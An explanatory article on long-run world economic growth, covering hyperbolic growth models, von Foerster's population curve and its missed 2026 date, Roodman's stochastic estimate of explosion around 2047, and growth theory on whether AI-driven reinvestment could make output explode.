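# Accelerating economic growth, and whether AI could cause an explosion in output

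## Growth rates, doubling times and what it means for growth to explode

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, fast enough to double every generation. Ten thousand years ago, output took millennia to double, and on average the world economy has grown faster as it has grown larger. A curve fitted to that pattern and extended forward reaches infinite output within a few decades. Output cannot become infinite, so the curve must fail at some point, and the dispute is over when it will fail and how much growth might speed up first. Artificial intelligence is relevant because machines that could do most human work, including research, might restore a feedback loop that drove the earlier acceleration and has since weakened.

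### Measuring the world economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, points out that GWP also equals the world's population multiplied by average income, since whatever people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP therefore doubles if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same.

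The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long GWP takes to double if that rate holds. At low rates, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the percentage, which gives 70 years at 1 percent and about 23 years at 3 percent. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Three percent is therefore a reasonable round figure for current growth.

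For the long record, the series that matters most here comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, another study from the same foundation. Some of its entries, in dollars of 1990:

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
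| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. The first doubling in the series, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion, took about six thousand years. Until 1820 almost all the growth came from population growth. Population rose 260-fold, while average income less than doubled. Since 1820 population has risen about sevenfold and average income more than thirteenfold.

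The $1.6 billion figure for world output in 10,000 BCE was calculated by multiplying 4 million people by $400, the annual income that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. The population figure comes from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such population estimates draw on ancient censuses and on studies of how many people a given form of farming could feed. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, defends this method on the grounds that if consumption per person stayed close to subsistence, which holds until about 1500, a reasonable estimate of population gives a reasonable estimate of output. From 1 CE onward, Roodman uses Maddison's income estimates, which at first cover only the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Changes in the early part of the GWP series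 therefore almost entirely reflect changes in estimated population.

Maddison's unit is the 1990 international dollar, which De Long (1998) explains in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*. To calculate it, one converts each currency at a rate that keeps purchasing power constant rather than at the market exchange rate, values goods at the prices of a country in the middle of the world income distribution, and scales the result so that the American figure for 1990 matches actual American income that year.

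De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of average income, and he used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from earlier population growth. Roodman reasonably drops this method, because the correlation comes from a period when the world was escaping subsistence and may not hold for the millennia before. De Long also multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that nobody could buy at any price in 1800. With that adjustment he puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $0.37 billion, and without it at $1.38 billion.

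A fourfold disagreement about the starting point is small beside a 46,000-fold rise, so the broad conclusion that growth accelerated does not depend on it. However, there are few independent checks on the estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts at a long-run world series, De Long's and Maddison's, and Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Working out the shape of the acceleration from such rough numbers is harder than showing that it happened, and may not be possible.

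### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Output rises by a larger amount each year, but always takes the same time to double. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start growing at 3 percent a year. One keeps that rate permanently, while the other's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles.

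| Output, as a multiple of the start | Years to double at a constant 3 percent | Growth rate at the start of the doubling, accelerating economy | Years to double, accelerating economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 23.1 | 3% | 16.7 |
| 2 to 4 | 23.1 | 6% | 8.3 |
| 4 to 8 | 23.1 | 12% | 4.2 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.1 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 16 to 32 | 23.1 | 48% | 1.0 |

(These figures treat growth as continuous. With growth added once a year, doubling at 3 percent takes 23.4 years.)

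Each doubling in the accelerating economy takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 16.7 years, 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on, and their sum never passes 33.3 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 33.3 years, at the end of which output is infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Over the same period, the economy with constant growth reaches 2.7 times its starting size.

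Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot put this kind of growth into an equation in 1960, for world population. Written for output y at time t, it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount by which output rises per unit of time. The constant s captures how much output people reinvest and how well the reinvestment works. Dividing both sides by y turns the left side into the growth rate, g:

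g = s·y^B

B, the scale effect, is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when output rises by 1 percent. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. If B is positive, growth is superexponential. People also call this hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate is proportional to a power of output. The accelerating economy in the table has B = 1.

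Starting from output y₀ at time zero, the solution for any B other than zero is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the quantity in brackets shrinks as time passes. Since it carries a negative exponent, output goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). That expression looks as if one would need to know s and the units of output to use it. One does not. The current growth rate is g = s·y₀^B, and substituting it in leaves

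time left = 1/(B·g)

With g at 3 percent and B = 1, the time left is 1/(1 × 0.03), or 33 years. With B = 0.5, it is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates from De Long's data and finds that an economy growing at 1 percent a year would diverge to infinity after about 200 years. The formula gives the same result for B = 0.5, which is close to Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55 for GWP.

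The formula is as sensitive to g as it is to B. If growth were 2 percent instead of 3, the two waits would be 50 and 100 years. An economy on this path also has to keep accelerating, even in the near term. With B = 0.5, growth that is 3 percent today should be about 3.5 percent in ten years and 4.3 percent in twenty. If growth instead stays at 3 percent for a decade, the singularity would still be 67 years away by the formula when the decade ends.

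### The demographic transition

The usual explanation for why a larger economy would grow faster is that more people have more ideas, better ideas help produce more food, and more food supports more people. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop. It only works while extra output leads to extra population. In the richer countries, that stopped happening from about 1880, when people began to have fewer children even as they became wealthier.

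Demographers call this fall in birth rates as incomes rise the demographic transition. It reached much of the rest of the world after the Second World War. According to United Nations figures Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Economists still debate the cause. One account, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology makes skills more valuable, so parents put more into educating each child and have fewer children.

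Von Foerster and his colleagues published just before the demographic transition went global. Their fitted equation sent world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date chosen at least partly as a joke. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) recounts that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. GWP growth slowed much less, because incomes kept rising and poorer countries such as China were catching up with richer ones. That is one reason to study output instead of population. But the value of B is estimated mostly from centuries when extra output led to a larger population, and it may not apply now that extra output largely raises incomes.

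### The 30 percent threshold

A singularity is a property of an equation and will never be observed in economic statistics. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a measurable threshold instead, defining explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At exactly 30 percent, GWP doubles every 2.6 years and rises almost fourteenfold in a decade, an increase that takes nearly ninety years at 3 percent.

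Davidson illustrates the pace with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. He does not require every field to move that fast. Fundamental physics could continue at its current pace if other sectors made up the difference.

The 30 percent threshold is a convention, and there is no economic reason to choose it over 25 or 40 percent. It remains in use, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses it in one of its scenarios for growth under AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which keeps a rebound from a collapse from counting as explosive growth. Suppose a war cut world output in half and rebuilding then raised it by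 40 percent a year for two years. Growth would exceed 30 percent in both years, but neither would count under the stricter definition because output would still be slightly below its prewar level.

Explosive growth, which means a very high growth rate, is easily confused with superexponential growth, which means a rising one. An economy that grew by 35 percent every year would be explosive but only exponential, with no singularity ahead of it. World growth in the late Middle Ages was well under 1 percent a year but may still have been superexponential. Under the equation above, growth is superexponential and eventually becomes explosive. The time left before the singularity is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so an economy growing at 3 percent spends nine-tenths of its remaining time getting to 30 percent. With B = 1, it would cross that threshold after 30 years and reach the singularity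 a little over three years later.

### Divergence, upward and downward

Equations of this family can also run the other way. Machines wear out, skills and knowledge get lost, and a fuller version of the equation subtracts a constant rate of decay, d:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) − d·y

If B is positive, there is one level of output at which reinvestment exactly offsets decay. An economy that starts even slightly above that level grows faster and faster because it has more and more to reinvest, while one that starts slightly below it keeps shrinking because it has less and less. This movement away from a steady path is called divergence, and it can end in explosion or collapse. In this simple equation, the explosion arrives at a definite date, whereas the decline approaches the constant rate d and continues indefinitely. Roodman also considers more violent declines, such as those that follow when an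 economy crosses environmental thresholds or suffers an AI disaster.

News reports often use "divergence" to mean a widening gap between countries. In October 2026, for example, the IMF noted a growing divergence between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not, according to Business Standard. This differs from divergence in the growth theorist's sense, and either can occur without the other. The gap between rich and poor countries can widen while GWP grows at a constant 3 percent, and world output could in principle explode while every country keeps its present share.

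## The case that ten thousand years of data point to an explosion

If growth has sped up as the world economy got larger, the simplest forecast is that it will keep speeding up. Since 1960, researchers have made that forecast by fitting the equation g = s·y^B to historical data, first on population and later on output, and extending the curve. The most careful version gives 2047 as the median date for infinite output.

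### The doomsday equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began from the fact that people affect one another. Roodman explains that exponential growth doesn't require this. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, the two together also grow by 1 percent, even if their inhabitants never meet. Real people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. The amount of contact depends on population size, so the growth rate should too. The equation allows for this by letting B differ from zero.

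The three researchers used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Their best fit had B very close to 1, which makes the curve simple. With the constant that Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, quotes from their paper, it is

population = 180 billion / (2026.87 − year)

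The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, according to HeadTopics' German-language summary, *Weltuntergang 2026*. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13.

The curve predicted world population well for about thirty years. It gives 5.3 billion people for 1993, when the actual figure was 5.5 billion, and in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, as IBTimes UK notes. After about 1993, population fell below the curve. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion people, three times the actual number.

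About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, according to HeadTopics. bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the day, dates the peak in population growth to 1963, while Roodman dates it to 1968. The difference hardly matters, because the growth rate in Roodman's series stays between 2.0 and 2.1 percent every year from 1963 to 1973. By 2020 it was below 1 percent. The United Nations now expects population to reach about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

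Demographers in the 1960s objected that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. That is true, but the curve would not have reached this limit until the spring of 2025. Population on the curve doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so a nine-month doubling begins when eighteen months remain. The forecast failed three decades earlier because people had fewer children. A growth curve can therefore fail long before it reaches any physical limit, and for reasons that its equation does not include.

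Yakovenko refitted the population record with data up to 2023 and found that von Foerster's curve still describes the years from 1700 to 2000, with the singularity moved to 2030. Before 1700, a much slower curve of the same family fits better, and it reaches infinity only in 3130. So the singularity date in the 2020s reflects three centuries of unusually fast growth, and the earlier record alone would have put it more than a thousand years later. Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.2 billion. The 2026 estimate is already slightly above that, although the World Bank figures he used are a little lower than the UN's.

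### Kremer's million years of population

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the same idea on population estimates going back a million years. He had no output data going back that far, so he assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence for most of history, which let him work with a single equation for population.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted population to the calendar date. Kremer instead used the population at each point in his series to predict its average growth rate until the next point, and chose the values of s and B that minimized the squared errors. This is a fairer test because if a plague cuts the population, the next prediction starts from the survivors, whereas a curve fitted to dates continues as if the plague had not happened.

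Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using data up to 1960. At that value, doubling the population multiplies the growth rate by 2.3. But 1960 is a convenient end point, because birth rates fell worldwide soon after. When Roodman fitted his own model to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he got 0.56, less than half of Kremer's estimate. The later data may not explain the whole gap, since the two studies also differ in method and in how far back they go.

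Roodman's main objection to Kremer's method is that it treats chance too simply. Kremer in effect added one random error to the growth rate of each interval, whether the interval lasted ten years or thousands. But if growth depends on size, a shock early in an interval changes the growth that follows. A good harvest, for example, leaves more people, who then grow in number faster. Over a long interval these effects compound, and a few possible histories end up far ahead of the rest. A single bell-shaped error doesn't capture this, so it makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they should be.

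### Roodman's stochastic model

Roodman wanted a model in which chance operates at every moment, so that the same equation could cover both the 5,000 years between his first two observations and the nine years between his last two. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Ordinary calculus describes smooth paths. Stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century, also handles paths that random shocks disturb continuously. With Y for output in billions of dollars, Roodman's equation is

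dY = (s·Y^(1+B) − d·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The bracketed part is the earlier equation with reinvestment and decay. The new term, dW, is an independent random shock in each instant dt, and σ sets the strength of the shocks. This kind of equation, called a stochastic differential equation, gives a probability distribution for output at each future date instead of a single path.

The exponent 1 + B/2 is there for mathematical convenience. It allows a change of variable, X = Y^(−B), that turns the equation into one with a known solution. X falls as output rises and reaches zero when output becomes infinite, so the economy explodes when X, which moves randomly, first hits zero. The mathematician William Feller had studied this process in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it, so exact formulas for the probabilities already existed. The drawback is that B controls both how growth accelerates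 and how the shocks scale with output. Roodman concedes that this could misstate how large a role chance has played in economic history.

He then looked for the values of s, B, d and σ that make the actual record most probable, judging each observation given the one before it. Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, the oldest count about a third as much as the newest. His preferred data start in 10,000 BCE and use one figure per decade after 1950. He gets these estimates:

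- B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.
- The decay rate d is about 0.003 percent a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Machines wear out far faster than that, but ideas may not, and Roodman suggests that ideas are what matters over such a long period.
- Starting from output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.
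- The probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69.

That last figure is so small because decay outweighs reinvestment in the fitted model only when world output is below about $69 million a year. Output in 2019 was a million times higher, and shocks of the size the model infers from history almost never add up to a fall that large. Including randomness therefore did not weaken the forecast of infinite output. However, the calculation assumes that the equation holds, and Roodman points out that his simulations also leave out uncertainty about whether the model's structure is right. Even a tiny chance that the equation stops applying would be far larger than 10^−69, and a similar equation for population did stop applying.

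To check his method, Roodman simulated many histories in which B was 0.552 and then tried to recover that value from each. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's method. He acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, since his own model had generated the data. The test does show that about three dozen data points are enough to estimate B precisely, provided the model is correct.

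### How the date depends on the data

Roodman fitted the model to several versions of the record. In the table, the standard error of each date is in brackets.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 (8 years) |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 (14 years) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 (7 years) |
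| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 (9 years) |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 (48 years) |

Using one figure per decade brings the projected explosion forward by about 20 to 25 years. Roodman does this because annual data contain booms and recessions. Growth tends to fall back after a good year, and annual figures exist only for the recent period, when output was high, so fitting the model to them can make it look as if large economies grow more slowly. The argument is reasonable, but he only mildly prefers the decade figures. Using every available year moves the median date to 2073.

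He drops the first 990,000 years because language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. Before then, a better hand axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever made it. The early population figures are also close to guesswork. And when he fits the model to the whole million years, using annual data for recent years, it implies a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off, which would make the growth that did happen a fluke.

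Population has almost the same B as output but explodes 128 years later. The formula for the time left, 1/(B·g), explains most of the difference, since population was growing by only about 1 percent a year in 2019. The equation does much worse with average income (GWP per person), which now accounts for most of the growth in output. When the equation is fitted to GWP per person and started in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. Roodman warns that the model suits this series less well, because people do not reinvest income per person in itself.

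Errors in the ancient data seem to matter less than the choice of sample. When Roodman cut the earliest output figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, the predicted date of the explosion moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. But both tests shift all the old figures in the same direction, so they provide little evidence about errors that would change the shape of the curve, such as a missing boom or slump.

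A more worrying result is that the predicted date moves later when recent data is included. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median year of explosion was 2031. With data to 2019, it was 2047. Nineteen more years of history therefore brought the predicted explosion only three years closer, from 31 years away to 28. De Long's figures, also cut off in 2000, gave a median of 2022, but no explosion happened that year.

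### Where the model fails its own tests

The superexponential model easily beats an exponential one in a formal comparison, but the exponential model assumes a single average growth rate for all twelve thousand years, which nobody believes. The comparison doesn't test the serious alternative, which is that history consists of several separate periods, each with its own growth rate. The researcher Ben Garfinkel raised this possibility in his critique of the hyperbolic reading.

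Roodman also checked where each actual figure fell within the range of outcomes the model predicted for it. If the model is right, these positions should be spread evenly across the range, with no pattern from one to the next. In histories simulated from 10,000 BCE, most figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which looks like a close fit. A harder test is to predict each figure from the one before. In that test the spread was acceptable, possibly because the sample was too small to reveal a problem, but the positions did show a pattern, with high ones following high ones and low ones following low ones.

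The pattern is clearest when Roodman fits the model only to earlier data. To predict output in 1820, he used data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the results. He then added 1820 to the data and predicted 1870, and output was again above the 90th percentile. The same happened in 1913. Since 1960, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicted.

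If the shocks were independent, growth should not exceed the model's predictions for a century and then fall short of them for sixty years. The growth process changed in a lasting way with the Industrial Revolution and changed again after 1960, when birth rates were falling across much of the world. The model cannot represent either change, so it treats them as a run of good luck followed by bad luck.

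The recent shortfall is large enough to show up in simple arithmetic. The doubling of output between 2000 and 2019 works out at 3.65 percent a year with continuous compounding. With B at 0.55, the time left is

1/(0.55 × 0.0365) = 50 years

which puts the singularity at about 2069. The fitted model has 28 years, and to get 28 from the formula, growth in 2019 would have to have been about 6.5 percent. The fitted equation does imply growth of about that size. With s at 0.000147 and output at 73,640 billion dollars, s·Y^B comes to 7 percent, nearly twice the actual rate. In other words, the 2047 date assumes that the world economy was already growing much faster in 2019 than it really was.

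If output were on a smooth path from 2019 to an explosion 28 years later, it would be 68 percent higher by 2026. At 3.5 percent a year, the IMF's growth figure for 2025, it would be 27 percent higher. Seven years is a short test of a model that covers twelve thousand years, and the pandemic fell within it, but every miss since 1960 has also been an overestimate. Someone who accepts B = 0.55 should therefore start from the economy's actual growth rate, which puts the explosion in the second half of the century.

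### The outside view

Roodman calls his study an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and does not present 2047 as a prediction. An outside view relies on how similar cases turned out, as when a planner estimates the cost of a bridge by checking how far similar bridges went over budget. An inside view relies on the details of the case itself, such as the bridge's drawings. Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they add an outside view to their inside view.

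The inside view of world growth is that it will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century. In the United Nations projections Roodman used, population growth slows from 1 percent a year to 0.7 percent by 2100 even in the high scenario. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Poorer countries grow faster, but only until they catch up. A forecaster in 1700 could have made an equally sensible case for slow growth and would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The outside view is a reminder that growth rates have changed drastically before, usually unexpectedly.

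Roodman writes that one can use an outside view without letting it override other views, and he expects the disagreement between them to be more useful than any single forecast. He takes the model's forecast of infinite output as a sign that it has been extrapolated too far. He draws on the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that a singularity in a model often marks a coming change of regime. World population fits this pattern, since its growth slowed. For output, Roodman thinks the change could be a large acceleration, most plausibly caused by AI, or a collapse.

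This modest use of the model is easier to defend than the date it predicts. Outside views usually draw on many comparable cases, but there is only one world history, and each observation in it depends on the one before. That is too little evidence to establish the probability of an explosion in a given decade, but it does count against treating 2.5 percent growth as the only realistic future.

Roodman also argues that steady growth needs explaining more than acceleration does. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept rising at much the same pace. He knows of no theory that explains this as simply as the standard theory of ideas explains acceleration. In that theory, many people can use the same idea at once, so doubling labor, machines and technology more than doubles output.

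## Why growth models diverge when every input can be reinvested

Roodman's claim that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth rests on a result about the standard growth model, which economists built in the 1950s to explain why rich countries grow steadily. The model produces steady growth because two of its inputs, labor and technology, grow at rates set outside the model. If the economy can instead invest in those inputs, as it does in machines, the same equations usually make output explode or decline.

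### Solow's steady growth

In the 1940s, growth theory implied that steady growth should almost never happen. Solow (1987) joked in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that visitors from Mars who had read this literature would have expected to find capitalism in ruins. Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had assumed that each unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and labor. Capital and labor then stay in balance only if the share of income that people save happens to equal the growth rate of the labor force times the capital needed per unit of output. Otherwise, unemployment or a labor shortage keeps getting worse.

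In 1956 Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, let firms substitute capital for labor. People save a constant fraction s of output and add it to the capital stock, while the labor force grows at a constant rate n. With k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker, his central equation is

change in k per year = s·f(k) − n·k

The first term is investment per worker. The second is the investment needed to give new workers as much capital as existing ones have. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last, so in the usual case the two terms become equal at some level of k. k rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above it. Once k settles, capital and output both grow at the rate n, and output per worker stops rising.

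To get rising incomes, Solow multiplied output by a level of technology that grows at a constant rate g. He often used a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. If capital has the exponent a and labor 1 − a, the growth rate of output settles at

n + g/(1 − a)

With n at 1 percent, g at 1.2 percent and a at 0.4, growth settles at 3 percent. The formula does not include the saving rate. If people saved twice as much, output would eventually be 59 percent higher than otherwise, but growth would return to 3 percent. If n and g were both zero, growth would eventually fall to zero.

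Labor and technology are exogenous in this model, meaning they affect output but output does not affect them. Capital is endogenous because the economy builds it from its own output. Roodman compares exogenous technology to an anchor dragging along the seabed, which limits a ship's speed without stopping it. He sees some humility in the assumption, since it left the causes of technical progress for later research. Taken literally, though, it implies that a society's wealth does not affect how fast its technology improves, even though richer societies spend more on research.

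### Ideas and increasing returns

In growth theory, technology means knowledge, such as how to make a phone, rather than the phone itself. The economist Paul Romer used the example of iron oxide. In 1990 people were putting it on plastic tape to record video, while a century earlier they could make images with it only by using it as a pigment. They had found far better instructions for using the same raw material.

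Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. A drill bit is rival, since two people cannot use it at the same time. Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me."

Imagine a second Earth with the same land, people and machines as the first. Because ideas are non-rival, it could use the first Earth's knowledge without inventing anything, and it would produce the same output. Doubling the ordinary inputs therefore doubles total output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Now suppose technology also doubles, so that any given set of ordinary inputs yields twice as much. Output is then four times the original. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling all the inputs, including technology, more than doubles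 output.

Increasing returns alone are not enough to make growth accelerate. Solow's model has increasing returns, since technology multiplies what capital and labor produce. But growth in the model stays steady because extra output doesn't speed up technological progress.

Roodman illustrates growth when every input can be reinvested with an economy that has labor, capital, human capital (people's skills and education) and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output a year. Over the first generation, it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Output is technology times the common level of the other three inputs, so it rises to 2 × 2 = 4. The economy can then invest four times as much, so each input gains 4 units in the second generation. The table extends his example by one more generation.

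| Generation | Units of each input | Output per year | Output as a multiple of the previous generation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| First | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 9 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 49 |

If technology had stayed at 1 while the other inputs received the same share of output, output would have grown at an ordinary exponential rate, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. In the full example, output is the square of each input, and each input grows by an amount proportional to output. When the process runs continuously, the growth rate is therefore proportional to the square root of output, so the scale effect B is 0.5. Roodman's estimate from twelve thousand years of data was 0.55. The match is partly luck, because he picked the example for its simple numbers, but the historical value is about what a simple theory of ideas would predict.

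### The condition for instability

The example leaves out wear and tear, and it assumes that research never gets harder or easier. Roodman's full model includes both. Each input changes according to

change in input i per year = s_i·A^(φ_i)·Y − d_i·(input i)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, s_i is the rate at which the economy invests in input i, and d_i is the rate at which that input decays. The exponent φ_i describes how better technology changes what a given investment buys. For technology, φ_A measures the returns to research. If φ_A is zero, a given research budget always adds the same amount of technology. If it is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive.

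Like the single-variable equation with decay, this system has a standstill at which investment exactly offsets decay. Roodman asks whether an economy slightly off that point would return to it. With α_i for the exponent of each input in production, and with both sums running over all the inputs including technology, it will not return if

Σ α_i·φ_i + (1 − φ_A)·(Σ α_i − 1) > 0

A standstill is unstable if the increasing returns from expanding every input outweigh any tendency for better technology to make further investment less productive.

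Roodman illustrates this with an exponent of 1 for technology and 0.3 each for capital, population and human capital. The remaining 0.1 belongs to natural resources, which he holds fixed. He also lets better technology slightly reduce investment in having children and slightly raise investment in educating them, to reflect the fall in birth rates, but these effects cancel out in the condition. What remains is

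0.9 + 0.1·φ_A > 0

so the condition fails only if φ_A falls to −9 or below. At −9, every doubling of technology would cut what a research budget achieves to 1/512 of its previous level. Roodman adapted a method from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who argue that ideas are getting harder to find, and estimated φ_A at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. At that value, each doubling cuts the yield to one-eighth. Research could become much harder than it has been and the model would still be unstable. Without the fixed natural resources, no decline in the returns to research would be steep enough to stabilize it.

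Roodman also simulated the model from a Stone Age start, with φ_A at −0.5 and in steps of ten minutes. Population starts at 1 and the other three inputs at 0.03117. Population falls at first because the economy cannot support so many people. After about five centuries, growth nearly stops, then picks up, and output reaches infinity around the year 1800. When Roodman lowered the starting value to 0.03107, about a third of a percent less, the economy shrank instead of taking off. The simulation shows that the same equations can produce both long stagnation and sudden takeoff. It does not explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did, because Roodman chose the starting value so that the explosion would occur around that date.

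The threshold of −9 looks comfortable, but it depends heavily on which inputs can grow with investment. Let R be the combined exponent of the ordinary inputs that can. With an exponent of 1 for technology, and without the small effects on children and education, the condition becomes

R + 1/(1 − φ_A) > 1

At the American estimate of φ_A, −3, the second term is 0.25, so R has to exceed 0.75 for output to explode. Roodman's R is 0.9, which includes 0.3 for population. In his model, all the inputs, including population, explode at the same moment. Since the demographic transition, though, extra output has largely stopped leading to extra people. Treating population as exogenous lowers R to 0.6 and raises the threshold for φ_A from −9 to −1.5. The American estimate is then below the threshold, so growth is stable. Output would grow twice as fast as population and would stop growing if population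 did.

So the strength of Roodman's result depends on labor. If more output leads to more workers, or to something that can replace them, the model is unstable even if research is as difficult as the American data suggest. Otherwise, those data point to steady growth.

Instability also does not mean that an explosion is near. When all the inputs are accelerating together and decay is negligible, the scale effect is

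B = 1 − 1/m

where m is the left side of the last condition. With R at 0.9 and φ_A at −3, m is 1.15 and B is 0.13. Using the formula 1/(B·g), an economy growing at 3 percent would then be about 256 years from infinite output. Roodman takes the much higher B in the historical data as a sign that φ_A was about zero over the very long run. The date of an explosion therefore depends on whether the recent American experience or the longer record is the better guide to research in the future.

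### The knife-edge

For output to keep growing at a constant rate when every input is endogenous, the parameters have to take exactly the right values. The reason takes only a few steps. Suppose output grows at a constant rate g. Each ordinary input receives a constant share of output, so it must also grow at g. Technology grows at g/(1 − φ_A), because the difficulty of research changes as technology advances. Weighting these growth rates by their exponents and adding them gives the growth of output, which has to equal the g at the start:

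g = g·(R + 1/(1 − φ_A))

Either g is zero or the bracket is exactly 1. In Roodman's illustration, the bracket equals 1 only if φ_A is exactly −9. At −8.9 a standstill is unstable and the economy can explode, while at −9.1 growth fades. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge. Roodman presents his result as an instance of a general one that Jakub Growiec published in 2007.

Some models that tried to explain technological progress within the model itself had this problem. Early versions of "new growth theory" in the 1980s assumed constant returns to capital, with capital defined broadly enough to include skills or knowledge. In the simplest version, the capital stock K grows by s·K^a each year, with a equal to 1. This is von Foerster's equation with B equal to a − 1, so steady growth requires a scale effect of exactly zero. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, judged the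 assumption of constant returns too fragile to build a theory on. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out that Romer's 1990 model, which describes innovation directly, relies on a similar assumption, but they argue that this kind of theory is more general than it appears.

Growth can stay nearly steady for centuries even if a is slightly off its knife-edge value of 1. If an economy of this kind starts out growing at 3 percent with a at 1.01, its growth rate would be 3.09 percent after a hundred years and would reach infinity after about 3,300. With a at 0.99, growth would be 2.91 percent after a century. Nobody could distinguish either economy from a perfectly steady one using two centuries of historical statistics. The knife-edge result therefore rules out growth that stays constant forever, but it does not make the steadiness of American growth since 1820 especially mysterious.

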